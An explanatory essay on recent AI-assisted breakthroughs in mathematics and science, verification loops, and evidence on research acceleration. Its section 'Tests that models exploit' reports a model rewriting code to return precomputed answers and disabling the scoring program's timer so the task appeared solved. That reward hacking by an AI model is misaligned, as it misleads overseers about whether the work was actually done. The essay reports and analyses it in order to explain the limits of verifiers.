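The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A 100 × 100 grid of points spaced one unit apart has 19,800 such pairs. Shrinking the grid until five steps equal one unit raises the total to 56,248, because each point away from the edges then has twelve others at the right distance instead of four. Four of these lie along its row and column, and the other eight lie three steps one way and four the other. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than grids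 of this kind as n grows. According to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved this. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that it was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. Near any point where the determinant is not zero, the map can be reversed. According to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse for the whole space. A counterexample would be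 a map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted one on 19 July 2026. A friend had suggested the problem, and Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the football World Cup final, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

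- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle within about a day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

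Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that the determinant of a map of this size could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero. Each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so brute force would be very unlikely to find it. This counts against the mathematician Andrew Blumberg's comment, reported by Smithsonian Magazine, that the result mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials".

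Tao explains that the map is polynomial multiplication written in another form. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of t − 1 and t² − 5t + 6, but also of t − 2 and t² − 4t + 3, and of t − 3 and t² − 3t + 2. Since three different pairs of factors give the same cubic, nobody can recover the pair from the product alone.

However, the multiplication is reversible close to any one pair whose factors have no root in common. Suppose a cubic has roots 1.01, 2 and 3, and we know that its linear factor was close to t − 1. The root 1.01 must then belong to the linear factor, and the other two to the quadratic. Multiplication is therefore reversible near every such pair but not overall, which is the combination a counterexample needs.

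Turning this into a map of ordinary three-dimensional space takes more work. One problem is that if the linear factor is at + b and the quadratic is ct² + dt + e, doubling the first and halving the second leaves the product unchanged, so the product does not determine the pair, even locally. Tao solves this by requiring a²e − abd + cb² to equal 1. This expression, called the resultant, is zero exactly when the factors share a root, so the requirement fixes the scale and also rules out shared roots.

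The pairs still have one dimension too many, so Tao also fixes one coefficient of the product by requiring ad + bc to equal 1. The products now fill an ordinary three-dimensional space. The pairs form a three-dimensional surface within the five-dimensional space of a, b, c, d and e, but this surface looks curved, and the conjecture is only about maps that start from ordinary, flat space.

Surprisingly, this surface is equivalent to flat space. If a is not zero, any choice of a, b and c determines d and e. If a is zero, the two requirements become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. Every slice of the surface with a fixed value of a is therefore a flat plane, and Tao shows that the slices fit together so that polynomial formulas in three coordinates describe the whole surface. In those coordinates, the multiplication is Fable's map, apart from trivial changes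 of variable.

The new idea is to combine these pieces. Factoring and resultants are textbook algebra, but nobody had noticed that the right slice through them refutes the conjecture. Apart from symmetries, there are three kinds of slice, and only one turns the surface into flat space. Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why it does.

Fable may not have found the map this way, since people worked out the explanation afterwards. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), one of the first geometric accounts came a day later from Andy Jiang, who also used AI.

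van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, reached essentially the same map by another route. Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985. A former student pointed out to him that the third number in Fable's map splits into factors, as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). This cannot happen in a map with a polynomial inverse. He therefore started with x + x²y + x³z, which also splits, and looked for two polynomials to go with it. At each stage he made the simplest choice he could and solved for the unknown coefficients. In the end one unknown, λ, remained, and it had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is −2/3.

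So a human could have found the counterexample with elementary algebra. But van den Essen knew that a counterexample existed and what one of its parts looked like. He writes that he at first thought it too much to hope that an even simpler polynomial, x + x²y, could be part of a counterexample in three dimensions, but his own result shows that it can.

Others soon extended the result. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes an infinite family of counterexamples that appeared a day after Alpöge's post, and constructs others in every dimension above two. Some of these send arbitrarily many points to the same place. Gao takes credit for the main idea and says Fable helped with the proofs and writing. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

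### The Navier–Stokes problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water flow. Mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could develop a point where its speed becomes infinite, but it can, at least in the idealised fluid of the equations.

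OpenAI used a system of about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents exchanged almost 5 million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

The overall strategy came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but in their version the outside force acting on the fluid became too irregular to satisfy the prize's rules. The OpenAI agents supplied the missing step, a way to keep the force smooth while the flow still broke down. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes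 of the story.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been using the same strategy with help from several AI models and had just solved a related problem about frictionless fluids. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck denied their work had influenced OpenAI's. The dispute affects how much credit the OpenAI system deserves for choosing its approach, but the agents still had to complete the proof. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same problem.

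### Two results about the limits of computation

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether a set of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all hold at once. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations of true and false, more than a million trillion trillion. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the puzzle in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, n (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026).

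Researchers had already found algorithms much faster than trying every combination, with running times of about 1.3^n. The hypothesis allowed further improvements but implied that the base could never fall below some fixed number greater than 1. OpenAI announced in October that its model had found an algorithm with no such limit. For any base b above 1, even 1.000001, the new algorithm's running time is less than b^n once n is large enough.

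A day later, Anthropic published its own algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits the discovery to an internal research version of Claude. The company says Claude found the core of the algorithm without human input. The algorithm also counts all the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether there is one. The paper is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

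The discovery has no direct practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions). The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. But the result matters a great deal in theory, because computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

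VP ≠ VNP concerns a different kind of calculation. The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum of products. Each product uses one number from every row and column, and half of the products have a minus sign in front. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs, ad + bc. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs let much of the determinant's sum cancel, which allows a shortcut that takes only several thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

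On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their models, that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a table grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s.

To prove VP ≠ VNP, a model also had to rule out every possible shortcut, including those that nobody has thought of. Sceptics could object that most of the other results show only that these systems are good at searching for exceptional objects, but the objection does not apply to this proof. It does apply to the refutations of the Jacobian conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which required only a single map and a single algorithm respectively.

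### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula estimates such counts. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at a trillion is at most about 1.1 million, and a similar limit applies to every larger number. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. In his version, all the function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

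Claude's first notable result in this area came from a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the attempt, which used an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. A single exception among the rest could still make the hypothesis false, so Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the result as progress on a related problem.

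On 20 November, Alpöge released the proof, 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people ran the code, and the two communities certified the next day that it proves the correct statement.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

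The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s for an easier version of the hypothesis, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution counts as ten zeros, there are at most ten solutions.

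Repeated zeros are easy to detect with calculus, but calculus does not work on whole numbers. Alpöge writes that the approach led him and Claude to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain could serve as one repetition. To study primes up to size X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge says this is the line that would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

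The proof is hard to judge in more detail because nobody has written a version people can read. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried and ended up with more than 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is, and the plane of the equator turns but remains the same plane. Mathematicians call such a line or plane an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that physicists use in quantum mechanics. It asks whether every linear operation on that space that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor must have a closed invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space.

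On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that gives an operation that preserves no such part. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. Unlike the Riemann proof, the five-page paper shows that a model's solution to a famous problem can be short enough for people to read.

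### Whether the models only recombined known methods

Sceptics can reply, in line with Yuan Cao's argument about recombination, that the models only combined methods that people had already invented.

If recombination means building something new out of existing parts, the reply is true but trivial, because all of mathematics is then recombination. Every step of a Lean proof follows from definitions and axioms by fixed rules, and so does every step of a human proof translated into Lean.

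In a narrower sense, it means applying a standard method to a problem it obviously suits. AlphaEvolve's small improvements may fit that description, but the Jacobian counterexample does not. The necessary algebra was available for all 87 years the conjecture was open, but specialists had not put it together. Van den Essen even knew the simplest form of the right starting polynomial.

Most of what people admire in mathematics lies between these two extremes. Kai Williams reports that Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas". By that standard, an unexpected combination is an achievement. People judge human work the same way. Martínez-Zoroa's method combines well-behaved solutions of an equation into a badly behaved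 one, and Buckmaster thinks he deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for that body of work. Luria's insight about bacteria connected them with a slot machine.

The question has no clear yes-or-no answer for humans, so it is a poor way to distinguish them from models. It is more useful to ask how distantly related the combined ideas were, how many experts had access to them without seeing the connection, and who chose to combine them. The answers vary by case. For the Navier–Stokes problem, two people had already made the decisive break with the usual approach. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the general direction and Claude supplied at least one of the main steps. For 3-SAT, according to Anthropic, the model found the core of the algorithm by itself.

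### Success rates in theoretical physics

Famous problems are a biased sample, because companies announce their successes. OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, which makes the successes hard to dismiss as flukes, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. Claude's failure with the Riemann hypothesis in August is public only because the attempt produced something useful.

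*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics that have definite answers. Nobody had published the calculations, so a model could not have memorised the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

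This result comes from only 50 problems, so the true success rate could be as low as about 89%, which would still be very reliable for work at this level. But a day of expert work is a small unit of research, and the physicists had already turned each question into a calculation.

### What the results refute

The results refute the claim that language models cannot in principle develop new solutions, and the narrower claim that today's systems cannot do so in mathematics and theoretical computer science. By Wyeth's own standard, the 2025 dispute is over. The criticism that these systems are unreliable still holds in a weaker form. It no longer applies to well-defined calculations in physics, but nobody outside the companies knows how often their systems fail on problems that experts have been unable to solve for decades.

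All of these problems had an exact statement and an answer that others could check, but many of the problems people want solved have neither. A doctor choosing a treatment for a patient with three illnesses, or a government trying to reduce homelessness, has to decide what would count as a good outcome, work with incomplete information and may never learn whether another choice would have been better. Kai Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding. There is little evidence that skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other kinds of work, so the mathematical results cannot rule out that possibility.

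Settling a stated problem is also not the same as building a theory. Blumberg compares the Jacobian result to a stone tablet from Moses inscribed only with the statement that cancer can be cured. He says Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his list because he expected that solving it would help mathematicians understand more about the subject. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, was also disappointed to learn how the conjecture fails without learning why.

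In that case the explanation followed quickly. Jiang used AI for the early geometric account, and Gao used it to work out the details of a more general construction. But the model's original answer was only a formula, and people decided that it needed explaining. To build a theory, a system would have to decide which facts belong together and which definitions make them easier to understand, and it would have no fixed statement to check its success against.

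The Riemann proof leaves far more to explain. According to Kai Williams, it is too long and rough to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere in mathematics. Mathematicians are also reading a 900-page draft of a separate proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can fix it, mathematicians may learn more from it than from 17 million lines of verified code.

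## Testing solutions

No mathematician can read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but the result is secure because a computer checked every step. A model that often makes mistakes can produce reliable results if something outside it catches them. The sceptics' case is stronger where no such check exists or where a check takes years.

### Proposing, checking and revising

LLM systems that make discoveries usually work in a loop. The model proposes a candidate, a verifier checks it, and the model uses the result to revise the candidate or try another. The loop works because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute or two, even if solving it took an hour.

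A verifier helps even more if it can check an answer piece by piece. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt will be right about one time in a million. If a program checks each step before the model goes on, the model needs two tries per step on average, or 40 in all. Real proofs are more complicated, because a step can be valid and still lead nowhere, and a proof checker doesn't detect that.

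The cost of checking each candidate matters too. If one candidate in 1,000 is right and each check costs a cent, checking costs about $10 per success. If each check is a $1,000 experiment, checking costs about $1 million per success. A model that is right this rarely is good enough in the first case but not in the second.

Verifiers can also be wrong, and they need to be more accurate when correct solutions are rarer. Suppose again that one candidate in 1,000 is right, and that a test accepts all the right ones but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 right and 999 wrong ones will pass, so about nine in ten of the accepted answers are wrong. If the test accepted only one wrong candidate in 100,000, about 99% of the accepted answers would be right.

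### From proof checkers to long-run outcomes

The main kinds of verifier differ enormously in speed and in what they can miss. The times below are rough:

| Verifier | Time for one check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker such as Lean | Seconds to hours | A formal statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
| Software tests | Seconds to hours | Any case the tests leave out |
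| Simulation | Minutes to weeks | Anything the simulation omits or gets wrong |
| Laboratory experiment | Hours to months | Faulty measurements, and differences between the laboratory and the world |
| Expert opinion | Minutes to weeks | Mistakes that experts share |
| Long-run outcomes | Years to decades | What would have happened otherwise |

The methods further down cost roughly more, but they do not become steadily less certain. A good experiment is better evidence than a simulation of it, and an expert's opinion is usually cheaper than an experiment but less reliable.

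Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the right one, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis. Software tests guarantee much less. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a test suite tries a tiny fraction of them.

Expert opinion is a weaker check when the experts work alongside the model. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to analyse a policy with help from an AI agent and recommend whether to continue it. For each of several analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this, and they went along with the agent on 86% of these decisions, against 50% expected by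 chance. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But the result is worrying for any plan in which models do the work and experts review it, because a reviewer who has adopted the model's reasoning can no longer check the work independently.

### How well models judge their own work

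Early studies found that models could not reliably judge their own answers, an ability that would make them much less dependent on outside verifiers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems. Its score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When the researchers used the known solutions to let it revise only its wrong answers, its score rose to 97.5%, so it could correct some mistakes but was poor at telling which answers contained them.

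Training can improve self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave a small Gemini model two attempts at each of a set of competition problems. Before the training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Afterwards, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. Both studies used models that are now long out of date, and current models routinely recheck their work while they reason, so the limitation reported in the 2023 paper was temporary.

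Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a model can check its answer by looking for an inconsistency or solving the problem a second way. In laboratory science, a model cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a molecule will work. Yu and colleagues warn that the probability a model gives a candidate and the model's own assessment of that candidate are both unreliable guides to quality, especially for candidates unlike anything in the training data. When they searched for better ways to train a neural network, combining an LLM with a statistical model reduced the network's prediction error by 2.4 times as much as using an LLM that relied on its own reflection.

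Philosophical arguments can't be tested by experiment. According to Newsroom America, METR found in November 2026 that models were worse than humans at scoring these arguments. METR probably used a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which it had listed among its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* how they built LMCA, which contains 560 short texts, each defending a position in a field such as decision theory or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Specialists rated the arguments, and a model has to rate the same ones. As Epoch AI explains, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. A perfect judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain noise.

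In August 2026 the best models were still well below that level. But scores on the wider index that includes LMCA had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that further training on this kind of task consistently improved a model's judgement, so the ability does not seem to depend on a mechanical verifier.

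One weakness of this evidence is that Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a model that noticed a flaw Cooper had missed would lose points. The benchmark can show whether models are catching up with a careful human judge, but it is not suited to showing that they have become better than one, which superintelligence would require.

### Knowing when not to answer

A model that cannot check an answer can still be useful if it recognises that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining. The firm gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and three lower figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026):

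| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These differences matter a lot in practice. Imagine two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first guesses wrong on 59% of the remaining 400 and declines to answer the others, it gives 236 wrong answers, which is 28% of all its answers. If the second guesses wrong on only 4% of the remaining 400, it gives 16 wrong answers, which is less than 3% of its answers.

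A model could achieve a low rate without good self-knowledge by declining too often and losing some questions it would have got right. Still, the range from 4% to 59% among leading models suggests that confident guessing is not inevitable in language models and that developers can change how often it happens. Astra has the highest rate of the four, although it is one of the strongest models of 2026 in science. A system that works with a proof checker loses only a little time on a wrong guess, but a doctor or a government adviser may have no quick way to find out that a confident answer was a guess.

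### Tests that models exploit

When a model searches for anything that will pass a test, it may find a way to pass without doing the task. METR documented an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster without changing its results. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated. The code also disabled a function that the scoring program needed to measure the time properly. Together, these changes made the program appear extremely fast on the test.

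Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. A test that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers at the start of training may accept far more by the end, once the model has learned which kinds of bad answer pass. The calculation about false acceptances is therefore optimistic, since it assumed a constant rate.

Developers can keep some tests hidden, change them often, or have people inspect surprising results. These measures help, but they make checking slower and more expensive. They also work best when someone already knows what a good solution looks like. An unexpected result can come from a good new idea or from a loophole the model has found.

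### Experiments in the physical world

Unlike a proof, which can be checked on a computer, a new protein has to be tested in a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task that researchers usually leave to specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to each of five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report by Nature's news team.

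Even a success rate of 11% is useful, because a laboratory can test many proteins at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, 26 designs would give a 95% chance of at least one that binds. Some targets are harder and would need more designs. Binding is also only the first requirement for a medicine. The medicine must then reach the right tissue, have the right effect there and do little harm elsewhere, all of which take longer to test.

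An AI system can run part of this loop itself. Jedlička describes hybrid systems, or "self-driving" laboratories, in which a model plans experiments and robots carry them out. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported one in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way of making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and cut the cost by 40% compared with the previous best method. People still prepared and loaded materials, and the result covered only one well-studied protein. But the model did test its ideas, since it proposed mixtures, received real measurements and used them to choose the next batch.

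Robots can run experiments quickly, but the results still have to be interpreted correctly. In 2023 a team at Berkeley announced that its automated A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The lab's software had misread many of the X-ray patterns used to identify the compounds.

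### Delays that thinking cannot shorten

Many delays in science are avoidable. Samples wait for a free machine, work stops while a postdoc is on holiday, and a team runs twenty experiments when three well-chosen ones would have been enough. More robots and better planning can shorten these delays.

Other delays come from the thing being studied. Under good conditions, the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, so a single cell takes about ten hours to produce a billion descendants. Luria had to wait for his cultures to grow, and a more intelligent biologist would have had to wait just as long. Crops need a growing season. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, and the effects of a change to primary schools on adult earnings take decades to appear.

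Running experiments in parallel does not help when each depends on the result of the one before. In ten years, a laboratory could run about 3,650 one-day experiments in sequence, or 120 that take a month, but only two that take five years. Before 2036, a system could therefore test and revise its ideas thousands of times in some parts of microbiology, but at most twice in a field that has to wait for five-year survival results.

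Better thinking can still reduce the number of rounds of testing, or find an earlier sign of the final result. For example, researchers may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long the patient lives. This saves years, but some drugs shrink tumours without extending lives, so the faster test is less reliable. An accurate simulation would save even more time, but researchers would have to check it against slow experiments before trusting it.

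How much these delays limit superintelligence again depends on the definition. Human experts face the same delays, so a system could be far better than all of them at medicine and still have to wait for clinical trials. The delays are a stronger objection to the idea that a system could quickly train itself to superhuman judgement in such fields, because it would get little feedback to learn from.

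### Does AI advance wherever checking is cheap?

If verifiers explain where AI succeeds, discoveries should have sped up most in fields where solutions are easy to check. METR tested something close to this in its August 2026 survey, *How much has discovery accelerated?* The survey collected public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithm design, and looked for a change in pace around January 2026.

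Software vulnerabilities showed the sharpest rise. A vulnerability is usually cheap to confirm, because a program that exploits it either works or doesn't. The last column below compares the pace in 2026 with the total for 2025:

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Annual pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
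| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | About 2.5 times |

The survey confirmed AI's part in 18 of the 39 OpenSSL discoveries, but only 37 of the 342 Firefox reports mention AI. Some of the rise may come from people searching harder for fear that attackers have AI. Serious vulnerabilities also increased less than minor ones. The number of reported vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited grew by 10%. The trend has continued since. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and attackers still exploited only about 1.4% of them.

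In mathematics, the survey found a likely but smaller acceleration. New preprints in combinatorics doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but these counts don't measure quality. Progress on lists of open problems is a better guide, and there was only a little. Mathematicians had resolved 13 problems on a list by Ben Green between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the first eight months of 2026, AI helped to resolve one more and half of another.

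This part of the survey is already out of date. When METR published it, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 26 years. LLM systems then helped solve two more, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, in less than three months.

### The puzzle of optimisation

METR examined seven series of improvements in algorithms and found no clear acceleration in any of them, even though finding faster or more efficient algorithms should be ideal work for AI, since anyone can run a program and time it. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. The record for compressing a large file of Wikipedia text has not improved since October 2023. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI contributions account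 for a fairly small share of the progress. AI does hold the acknowledged record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images. It cut the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but earlier records sometimes cut the time by as much.

Some of the series are poor tests. The one for Gurobi, a commercial program for problems such as scheduling, has one data point a year and ends in 2025. Another tracks how many steps it takes, in theory, to multiply very large tables of numbers, and each improvement is a mathematical proof, not a program anyone can time. But these flaws don't explain the result for Stockfish, whose record is detailed and up to date.

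The first of METR's four possible explanations is spending. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and nobody has announced anything similar for chess programs. However, people have spent heavily on the language-model contest, with meagre results so far.

Secrecy is another possible explanation, and a plausible one for AI companies. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve sped up one part of Gemini's software by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. OpenAI reports that a model helped make its text generation more than 15% more efficient. Companies have good reasons to announce only some of these gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. But secrecy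 cannot explain the flat record of Stockfish, because its code is public and anyone may improve it.

The survey also suggests that the data may be too poor to show a change, or that optimisation may be harder for language models than finding bugs. The same pattern could also arise because the two series count different things. Every new vulnerability adds one to the total, but an optimisation counts only if it beats the record. If attempts vary at random around a fixed level of quality, the expected number of records in n attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. A thousand attempts produce about 7.5 records on average, and ten thousand produce about 9.8. Ten times as much effort could therefore find nearly ten times as many bugs, as long as there are plenty left, but add only two or three records. AI has to produce better attempts to speed up a series of records.

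Newer tests suggest the attempts are getting better. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports on 100 scientific programs that models had up to 12 hours to improve. Hidden tests scored the results, which makes loopholes harder to exploit. Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of the programs. METR based its high rating of Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly on a restricted version of the same language-model contest in which AI had contributed little by August.

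People also make more progress when they use a better model. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives a language model further training. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

However, an expert's solution to a scientific programming task is usually much easier to beat than a world record. Stockfish's developers have been tuning the program for well over a decade, and few easy improvements can be left. Being able to check solutions easily seems to let AI catch up with competent specialists quickly, but it doesn't guarantee rapid progress on problems people have already worked on thoroughly. METR's survey ended before the release of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, so the public records for 2027 will be a much better test of whether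 these models can speed up progress on such problems too.

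## Finding analogies and forming new concepts

Someone has to come up with an idea before anyone can check whether it works. Scientists often find ideas by analogy, as Luria did when a slot machine made him think of bacteria. Sceptics doubt that language models can do the same. Some go further and claim that models can only combine concepts from their training data, never form new ones. Researchers have tested the claim about analogies much more thoroughly than the claim about concepts.

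### Relations and surface likeness

According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner, an analogy carries a structure of relations from a familiar domain to an unfamiliar one. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) gives the example of a student who hears that electric current is like water flowing through a pipe. Pressure corresponds to voltage, the flow of water to the current, and a narrow stretch of pipe to a resistor. In both, a stronger push increases the flow and a narrower path reduces it, but the wetness of the water doesn't carry over. Surface likeness alone doesn't make a useful analogy. A garden hose looks much more like a rope than like an electric circuit, but studying ropes won't teach anyone how water flows.

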